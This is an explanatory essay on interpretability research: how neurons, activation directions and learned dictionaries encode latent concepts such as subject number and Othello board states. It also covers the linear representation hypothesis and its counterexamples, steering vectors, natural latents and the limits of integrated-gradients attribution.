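# Concepts or neurons: identifying the latent features a neural network uses

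## What are neurons, input features and latent concepts?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets by repeated small corrections. The people who train a network choose the procedure and the data, but not the method the finished network uses to turn an input into an output, and they usually do not know what that method is. Interpretability research tries to recover it. It can describe a network in terms of the parts of the input that matter, the network's individual units (its neurons), or more abstract quantities that a pattern of activity across many units encodes. Statisticians call such an abstract quantity a latent variable. If a person can name it, as with "the subject is plural", it is a concept.

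Subject-verb agreement in English shows how neurons, input features and latent concepts differ. Llama 3.1 8B is an open language model from Meta with about eight billion weights. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It continues "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Why does it choose "are" after "The parents"?

### Three answers to one question

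At the level of the input, the model's preferred verb depends on the token "parents", since changing it to "parent" changes the verb. Input attribution methods extend this check by scoring how much each input feature, such as a token of text or a pixel of an image, influences the output. These scores are more informative when a sentence contains competing cues, as in "The key to the cabinets", where the verb should agree with "key" even though "cabinets" is closer. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attribution identifies influential inputs without explaining how the model processes them.

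An explanation at the level of neurons lists the individual units a network uses. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, and each neuron has one number, its activation, at each token position. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how few of them could account for subject-verb agreement. They set all neurons outside a chosen set to their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two, preserved nearly all of it, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Some of these neurons have a recognisable role. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 4140 of layer 17 matters at the subject noun, and it takes large positive values on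 plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons are in very late layers and track whether the coming verb is singular or plural.

At the level of concepts, the answer is that the model represents the subject as plural. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, searched six language models for directions in activation space that vary a good deal between prompts and also strongly affect the choice of verb. In Llama 3.1 8B a single direction at layer 28 was enough. Schiffman scored agreement as the probability that a plural subject gives a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular subject does, so that 0.5 is chance. The intact model scored 0.81. With the direction erased it scored 0.21, and with the activations reflected to the opposite side of it, 0.09, which means that it now mostly chose the wrong verb.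 (Erasure alone might be expected to give 0.5. The prompts also contain a second noun of the opposite number, and that noun probably takes over.)

In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) had already obtained a similar reversal in BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. Its verbs went from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect. They also found that the encoding of number moves from the position of the subject to the position of the verb, which a list of influential tokens would not have revealed.

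These answers are compatible, because the token activates the neurons and the neurons help compute the concept. The concept "the subject is plural" covers "parents", "secretaries" and "they" in one phrase, but somebody had to think of looking for it. Listing the neurons requires no such guess, but the list has 200 items.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Llama is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It first turns each token into a vector, which for this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at each token position and that every later block reads from and adds to. A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving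 out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ does this:

stream(ℓ) = stream(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities. All the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training.

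In "The parents", the noun is the last token, so its plurality is already at the position where the model must predict the verb. In "The key to the cabinets", attention must carry the grammatical number of "key" across three tokens or more. Each block only adds to the stream, so the stream's current value is always the token's initial vector plus a list of contributions, and we can examine what each contribution did.

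### A gated neuron and its two poles

The contributions of an MLP block break down further into those of its neurons. In early transformers, a neuron computed one weighted sum of the stream and passed it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Most recent models use gated neurons instead. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design, used in models including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral.

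A SwiGLU neuron has three fixed weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream: a gate vector g, an "up" vector u and an output vector w. If x is the vector that the MLP block receives, the neuron's activation is

a(x) = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the neuron adds a(x) times w to the residual stream. The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing, which measures how far x points along g or u. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large negative ones to nearly zero, but in between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. The factor u·x can have either sign. Four cases follow:

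| g·x | SiLU(g·x) | u·x | a(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 |

A ReLU neuron is either off or on, while a gated neuron can be strongly positive, adding w to the stream, or strongly negative, subtracting w from it. Arora and colleagues therefore describe the two poles separately and label them L17/N4140+ and L17/N4140−. Which pole gets the plus sign in training is arbitrary, since reversing the signs of both u and w would leave every output of the model unchanged.

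The two poles are opposites on the output side, but they need not be on the input side. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that the large activations at both poles occur where the gate is positive, as in the first two rows of the table. When g·x and u·x are of similar size, the activation's magnitude grows fastest along g + u at the positive pole and along g − u at the negative pole. If g and u have equal length, those two directions are at right angles, so a neuron can respond to unrelated content at its two poles. Neuron 12056 of layer 19 seems to be an example. Arora and colleagues found large negative values on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive values on plural forms of the Spanish and Portuguese verbs for "to be able to".

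The small activations in the last row occasionally have the clearest meaning. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". Its gate and up values were both negative in about 17% of cases. Among these cases, the strongest activations came where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". The other sign combinations had no obvious connection with "again". A tool that listed only the neuron's largest activations would have missed this pattern.

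What a neuron detects can differ from what it writes. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares a gated neuron's output vector with its two input vectors. The neuron adjusts something already present in the residual stream if they are similar, and writes something new if they are orthogonal.

### Directions and privileged bases

Schiffman's number axis is not a neuron. It is a direction, a fixed weighted combination of the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. To read it, one projects the stream onto it: multiply each coordinate by its weight and add up the results, which gives one number saying how plural or singular the current state is. Projections of a sum add up, so for a direction d (again leaving out the rescaling steps),

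d·stream = d·(initial vector) + d·(attention outputs) + the sum over all earlier neurons of a(x) × (d·w).

The last term connects neurons to concepts. A neuron moves the model towards "plural" to the extent that it is active and its output vector points along d. Hundreds of neurons may each contribute a little to this movement, and any of them may also push along many other directions.

A basis is a set of directions that can be combined to make any vector in a space in exactly one way. It has as many directions as the space has dimensions, and a vector's coordinates are the amounts of each direction needed to make it. Any space has infinitely many bases, and interpretability researchers ask whether one of them should be studied first. A basis is privileged when the network's architecture makes it different from the others.

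In principle, the architecture gives us no more reason to expect a meaning in coordinate 1,203 of the residual stream than in a random direction. Suppose we rotate every vector in the stream, and apply the same rotation to all the weight vectors that read from it or write to it. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so every g·x and u·x keeps its value, every neuron fires as before, and the model gives the same outputs, even though the 4,096 coordinates of the stream are now different numbers.

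The hidden activations inside an MLP block are different, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, two ReLU neurons turn the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes, which are the individual neurons. The same is true of gated neurons, because SiLU and the multiplication also act on each neuron separately. The MLP block's output loses this property because the output vectors mix the neurons together. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is why agreement circuits (the sets of units that account for a behaviour) were about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP activations than when they were coordinates of MLP outputs.

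Training can favour particular axes in a transformer's residual stream, even though the architecture leaves them arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reported that the stream's coordinates stand out from random directions in trained transformers. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights in training, which rescales the update to each weight individually. Later work supports this explanation. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reports that the effect disappeared in a model of 12 million weights when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the mechanism in a matrix-fitting problem, where rotating the axes made no difference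 to gradient descent beyond rounding error but changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size.

A privileged basis gives a reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful, but it does not guarantee that each neuron stands for one concept. A network may store more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping the concepts, which is called superposition.

### The word "feature"

The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature, which causes much confusion. In work on attribution, a feature is a part of the input. Linguists and many machine-learning researchers use the word for a property of the input, as when Hao and Linzen call subject number a feature. In papers on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations in terms of a large learned dictionary, it often means only an entry in that dictionary. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a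 geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and also affects how that concept is expressed in the model's behaviour.

That last definition requires a feature to affect behaviour, so under it we cannot ask whether a model uses a feature that somebody has found. We therefore use the wider definition of Arora and colleagues, for whom features are the discrete units over which one traces a computation. A feature here is a candidate unit of explanation inside a model, whether a neuron, a direction or a dictionary element. Calling it a feature does not imply that it has a clear meaning or that the model depends on it. We always call tokens and pixels "input features" and dictionary entries "learned features".

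The meanings of "neuron" and "concept" also vary. Some papers extend "neuron" to the coordinates of the residual stream. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses it more narrowly, for a hidden unit of an MLP block, which distinguishes the MLP's privileged axes from the residual stream's arbitrary ones. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that match no human category. Those are latent variables too, but "concept" is best kept for those a person can name.

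### Which units, and does the model rely on them?

Research on deep networks began with single neurons, and moved towards directions and learned dictionaries after many neurons turned out to respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches, independent of this shift. Reverse engineering splits the network into components, describes what each one does and then tests the descriptions. Concept-based interpretability starts from a list of concepts and looks for the components that correspond to them. For the same piece of grammar in the same model, Arora and colleagues found 200 neurons by reverse engineering, while Schiffman found one axis using the concept-based approach.

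Someone who wants to explain the model must therefore decide which units to describe. The choice affects how long the explanation is, what it can leave out and whether it also applies to another model.

The other question is how to show that the model relies on a unit once somebody has described it. Plurality correlates with many things in English text, and a feature may track it without contributing to the choice of verb. The evidence from Llama and BERT is persuasive because the verbs changed when the researchers changed the activations. But Hao and Linzen cite earlier experiments in which researchers located a linguistic property in a model's activations and altered it, with little effect on the model's behaviour.

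## What does it mean for a network to represent a latent variable?

Llama learned only to predict the next token, so why would it encode the number of the subject at all?

Suppose that the data x depend on variables z that nobody observes. For a piece of text, z might include the topic, the writer's mood and the number of the subject. The best possible prediction averages over the values that z could have:

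P(next token | text so far) = Σ_z P(next token | z, text so far) × P(z | text so far)

The second factor is the probability of each value of z given the text. The model is never given z during training, but training penalises poor predictions, so tracking this factor, or something that serves the same purpose, lowers the model's loss.

The quantity a network stores to make its predictions can differ from the latent variable z. For example, if a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely at the start, then after seven heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or two thirds. The latent variable is the coin's bias, but a network could make the ideal prediction every time by storing the number of heads and the number of tosses.

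We therefore need to distinguish the latents of the data (here the bias), the latents the model encodes (here the two counts), and the concepts people have words for. These often coincide, but they don't have to. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of a program's loop counter, which has an exact role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network might well encode such a variable, and someone starting from a list of human concepts wouldn't think to look for it.

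### Othello-GPT: black and white, or mine and yours?

We can compare the model's variables with the data's most easily when we know what produced the data. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named a square, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

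After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before. Memorisation doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues also trained a version without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The latent variable here is the state of the board, which anyone can work out from the moves. Li and colleagues looked for it by training probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, mislabelled more than 20% of squares at every layer, little better than the error of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer mislabelled as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the board, but not in a simple linear form. They then adjusted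 the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one disc flipped, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the altered board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained model with different labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by whether it was black or white. A linear probe for the new labels was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with at most 75% for linear probes for black and white.

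A little arithmetic explains the gap. Write a disc's colour as +1 for black and −1 for white, and the turn as +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

mine = colour × turn, and so colour = mine × turn.

A disc's colour is the product of "mine" and the turn, and a weighted sum cannot compute a product. A disc with "mine" equal to +1 is black on half of the turns and white on the other half, so a linear probe for colour can detect that the square is occupied but does little better than chance at identifying the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can combine "mine" with the turn and recover the colour. The nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found was therefore in the translation from the model's variable to theirs. The model's variable is a sensible one because it makes the rule for legal moves the same for both players.

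Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the mistakes. The model averaged 2.72 mistakes per board with no intervention, 0.12 with the earlier method and 0.10 with vector addition. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

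The board representation does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues often found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves could be read at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. They suspect the model uses a shortcut, since most of the few empty squares late in the game are legal moves. But editing the board representation in endgames changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 mistakes on average, so the model probably uses both the representation and the shortcut. They also found a linear representation of which discs had just been flipped, a variable they had not expected a transformer to need.

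Othello-GPT is small and plays one game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the experiment with seven kinds of model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the layout of the board.

### Belief states: encoding uncertainty about a latent

In Othello, the moves determine the board completely. Latent variables usually remain uncertain given the text, so it is most useful for a predictor to encode a probability distribution over them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers do this using data from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step.

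One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 90% or moves to either of the others with probability 5% each. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 85%, and each of the other tokens with probability 7.5%. An observer sees only the tokens. Let the row vector η hold the observer's current probabilities for the three states, and let entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ be the probability of moving from state i to state j while emitting token x. Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities:

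η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator sums the entries of the numerator and makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Each entry of the matrix for token A is the probability of a move times the probability that the new state emits A. Staying in the first state and emitting A has probability 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, and arriving there from each of the other two states and emitting A has probability 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. The first column sums to 0.765 + 2 × 0.0425 = 0.85. The other two states emit A 7.5% of the time, and their columns sum to 0.075 each.

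Before any token arrives, all three states are equally likely, so η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is A, we add up each column of A's matrix and divide by three, which gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). These sum to 1/3, so we divide by 1/3 to get (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, multiplying this vector by B's matrix and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives roughly (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The observer now favours the second state, but because of the earlier A, still considers the first state much more likely than the third.

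Three probabilities that sum to 1 define a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from its 64-dimensional residual stream. The predictions reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the pairing between sequences and probabilities, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the method does not always produce a fractal. A regression fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%.

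The triangle could reflect next-token probabilities, which are all the model needs, rather than belief states. A different process in the same paper distinguishes the two explanations, because some of its 36 belief states imply identical predictions for the next token and differ only about later ones. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between points in the model's activations with the distances between the corresponding belief states, and found a close match (R² = 0.95). The match with next-token probabilities was much worse (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole structure, which appeared only when they joined the activations of all layers.

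These systems were very small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues read out the belief states but didn't edit them, so the evidence that the model uses them is weaker than in Othello. They point out that Othello fits their theory, because the moves determine the position and a belief state is then simply a board. But the full set of belief states for such a game would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has. If large models represent belief states in a similar way, they must compress them, and nobody yet knows what information they keep.

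### Why look for latents at all?

People usually ask about a model in terms of concepts, such as whether it treats the user as a child or whether it encodes a statement as false while asserting it. To answer such a question from a list of active neurons, someone must first translate the list into those concepts.

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* makes a related argument about human values. Suppose an AI system shows a person pictures from two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, out of the camera's view. The person ranks the two worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide if they knew about it. They care about a variable in their understanding of the world, and the pictures are poor evidence of it. Similarly, a description of only a model's inputs and outputs is poor evidence of the variables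 the model represents internally.

This is a reason to want an explanation in terms of concepts, but it doesn't show that the model has any variable matching ours, because two systems can make the same predictions with very different internal structures. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of Alice, who treats a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob, who predicts the same numbers with a big neural network. Could Alice be sure of finding the die's bias somewhere in Bob's model?

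Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that she can under certain conditions. Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural over them if it satisfies both of these:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

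Temperature is their standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, we can measure any reasonably large region to get the temperature of the whole. Once we know the temperature, knowing the detailed motion of the molecules in one region barely helps us predict the motion in a distant one. The bias of a die is another example. If X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ is the next 500, we can get a good estimate of the bias from either set.

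Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. Then Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Redundancy makes Alice's latent part of that shared information, so Bob's latent determines it. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. X₁ and X₂ each satisfy mediation, so Bob could have used either as his latent. For Alice's latent to be determined by any latent Bob might choose, she has to be able to recover it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

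The theorem also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin of unknown bias. The second batch almost determines which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair toss has 1 bit). Their theorem then guarantees that any variable that makes the two batches independent, such as the bias, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

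Natural latents don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell say, which may limit how far this helps with a language model. For example, both the noun and the verb in "birds fly" show that the subject is plural, but knowing this doesn't make them independent, because birds are more likely to fly than to boil. Subject number comes much closer to being a natural latent if X₁ is only the ending of the noun and X₂ only the ending of the verb. How close it comes therefore depends on how we divide up the observations, and the theorem takes that division as given.

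The guarantee also allows Alice's variable to be an arbitrarily complicated function of Bob's. In Othello-GPT, a disc's colour is a very simple function of "mine" and the turn, but linear probes still missed it. Even someone who knows that a translation exists may look for the wrong kind.

Others doubt the whole approach. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed the research programme that later produced the theorem, and criticised its progress, its methods and its relevance to AI alignment. They separate the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, which experiments can test, from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions. A commenter on *natural latents the concepts* objects that the theory is circular because it starts from our concept of dogs and works backwards to conditions that dogs satisfy. The commenter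 contrasts this with thermodynamics, whose abstractions were developed after people had studied how heat behaves. The theorem seems to me sound and useful as a statement of what would make translation safe, but whether a given concept meets its conditions in a given model has to be tested.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Suppose that a model does encode a latent variable. What form does the code take? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, on which concepts correspond to directions in activation space. In a widely used formulation, a vector of activations is approximately a sum

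x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …,

where each d is the fixed direction of one feature and each x says how strongly that feature is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) contain a note by Chris Olah that reduces the hypothesis to two properties. Composition as addition means that the model represents two features together by adding their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that a stronger or more confident feature has a longer vector in the same direction. If a text probably refers to Monday but leaves some doubt, the "Monday" vector should be shorter.

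Much of interpretability becomes easier if networks represent features as directions in activation space, because we can then read a feature by projection, change it by adding a vector and measure how much each component of the model contributes to it. Nanda and colleagues used this to trace how Othello-GPT computes which squares are empty. For each square already played, attention heads in the first layer write a vector roughly opposite to the "empty" direction (the average cosine similarity is −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite).

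Smith distinguishes the weak hypothesis that some or many of the features a network uses are directions from the strong hypothesis that all or nearly all of them are. Examples such as "mine" and subject number support the weak hypothesis, but they cannot establish the strong one, however many there are, particularly because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. In Smith's account, neither hypothesis assumes that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand. For example, a loop counter could be a linear feature and still make no sense to anyone who looked at it in isolation.

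### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. To exclude those made by simply combining one-dimensional features, they call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, and dog breeds are mutually exclusive, so neither would count as a true multi-dimensional feature.

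In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the twelve months. A circle fits better than a line because the order wraps around, so Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. Engels and colleagues intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as which month comes a given number of months after another. The interventions changed the answers, which is evidence that the models use the circles.

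Olah replies in the *Circuits Updates* that one-dimensionality was never the important part of the hypothesis. A circle can still satisfy addition and scaling, with each point defining its own direction, and Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense that they occupy a small linear subspace. I think this is right, though it makes the hypothesis less simple. A list of separate directions for Monday, Tuesday and so on would leave out the order of the days, which the arithmetic depends on.

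Even a clear shape can suggest the wrong algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama calculates the month six months after August using the periodic features it uses to add ordinary numbers, rather than by rotating halfway around a circle of months, as the circle might lead us to expect. These features have periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit base 10 rather than a cycle of twelve. The same 28 MLP neurons perform the addition for months, weekdays and hours. On this account, Llama first adds six to August to get 14, then converts 14 to February. This may be compatible with the circle, which could represent the month that the model reads or produces while other features represent the sum.

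### Codes that use magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides a more serious counterexample. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store all information they retain in a single vector, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens. All the networks learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

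Under the linear hypothesis, each position in the sequence has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues tested this by swapping the contents of a candidate subspace between two sequences and checking whether the network then repeated the right mixture of the two. This worked in large networks and failed completely in small ones. The small networks seemed to store every token in the same space at a different scale for each position, which the researchers call an onion representation. Decimal notation works similarly. We can store 3, 7 and 2 in the number 3.72 and recover them by peeling off one digit at a time, but no multiple of 3.72 gives us the 7. To test whether the networks used an onion representation, the researchers changed one token by adding the difference between the new and old token vectors, scaled for the position.

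| Units in the network | Success when swapping linear subspaces | Success when editing at the right scale |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

In the small networks, the length of a vector encodes a token's position in the sequence rather than how strongly the token is present, so scaling a vector does not represent intensity. This refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks. The result is weaker evidence about large language models, because networks with enough room did develop linear subspaces, and because a transformer does not have to store a whole sequence in one vector. But language models have to store far more than nine tokens, so it's not obvious that they have enough room.

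### One direction, four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), Hewitt looked for failures of the hypothesis in ordinary language models by steering them, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt used gradient descent to find one direction v and four magnitudes, such that adding v at each magnitude steers the model towards a different task and not the other three. One task was to write responses with negative sentiment. If scaling a direction changed the intensity of the concept it represents, adding more of v should have produced more of the same behaviour.

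In another experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer well for a different task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. Under the linear hypothesis, the sum should have combined the two behaviours.

The obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers freely to produce the required outputs, so it may find activations that don't occur when the model reads normal text. Researchers often prefer vectors from sparse autoencoders, or the difference between a model's average activations on texts with and without a concept, but Hewitt sees no reason to call those more natural. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and vectors found by gradient descent steer better with fewer side effects. Anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.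 Hewitt allows that such a definition may exist.

I find this convincing as a warning about steering, but less so as a refutation of the hypothesis. The experiments establish that the later layers can respond very nonlinearly to one direction, but the hypothesis, at least in its most interesting form, is about the activations a model produces on its own. A reasonable first attempt at the definition Hewitt asks for would be to check whether ordinary text ever moves the activations that far along v, and whether that text is related to the task. Until someone does this, we can't tell whether the four tasks share a direction in the model's own activations or only in its response to steering. In either case, successful steering with a vector does not show that its direction represents the concept.

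The vectors that researchers do consider natural for a concept also differ from one another. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into learned features that include the one for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model, the matching feature was among the top 20 features in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The steering vector, the learned feature or both must therefore differ from the concept's direction.

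Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and cites Smith's distinction for this reason. Hewitt objects to the habit of relying on linearity in general, especially in safety work, and would judge each method there by how well it controls or monitors the model. Smith has also become more confident, writing in a later review that the essay's title should have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong".

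Smith's main reason comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can act on knowledge that no part of it explicitly represents. A chess player may well have a mental picture of the board, but something must still turn that picture into a legal move. If this required a further representation of how knights move, something would have to read that representation too, and so on without end. At some point the system must simply behave correctly without reading another representation. Othello-GPT has activation directions that represent the discs, but the rule that a move must trap a line of opposing discs may exist only in how its weights combine those directions. If so, no probe of its activations, however good, would find a variable that stands for the rule.

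## What can inputs and outputs reveal about the features a model uses?

We can give Othello-GPT positions and look at its moves to find out whether it follows the rule that a move must trap a line of discs, even if no activation in the model represents that rule. This kind of evidence requires no assumption about how the model encodes anything. Input attribution scores the parts of a single input, while behavioural tests use inputs for which two hypotheses about the model predict different outputs.

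### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient. For an image classifier, the gradient is the list of partial derivatives of a class's score with respect to the pixels. Each derivative measures how the score changes when one pixel is made very slightly brighter. A saliency map displays this list as an image.

Gradients are misleading where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, a neutral input such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

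IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to approximate the integral.

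Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but very different functions can have identical attributions. For example, the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), with α running from 0 to 1. For f = x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line. Its integral is 1/2, so x₁ receives 1/2, and by symmetry so does x₂. For f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, both derivatives are 1/2 everywhere, so x₁ and x₂ again receive 1/2 each.

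| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing either input reduces the product to zero, but not the average. On inputs of 0 and 1, the product computes the latent variable "both are present" and the average computes the fraction present, yet their attributions are the same. Any complete method that gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs must assign 1/2 to each input for both functions at (1, 1). This includes SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding each input over all possible orders. The plain gradient at (1, 1) distinguishes the product from the average, but not from x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has the same value and gradient as the product at that point.

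Products of this kind occur in real models. In Othello-GPT, "mine" is a disc's colour times the turn. If colour and turn were inputs to a network, giving each half the credit would not show that the network multiplies them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each input cannot represent some very simple functions of one group of correlated inputs.

*Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, gives the example of a heatmap that highlights the T-wave. The network may be using the wave's height, its shape, or the length of the QT interval, which ends with that wave, and the heatmap doesn't show which. Concept activation vectors can score named concepts instead of pixels, but they require access to the model's activations. The study also compared networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, and their attribution maps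 had an average correlation of only 0.52. The attribution methods aren't necessarily at fault, because networks with similar accuracy may rely on different parts of the signal.

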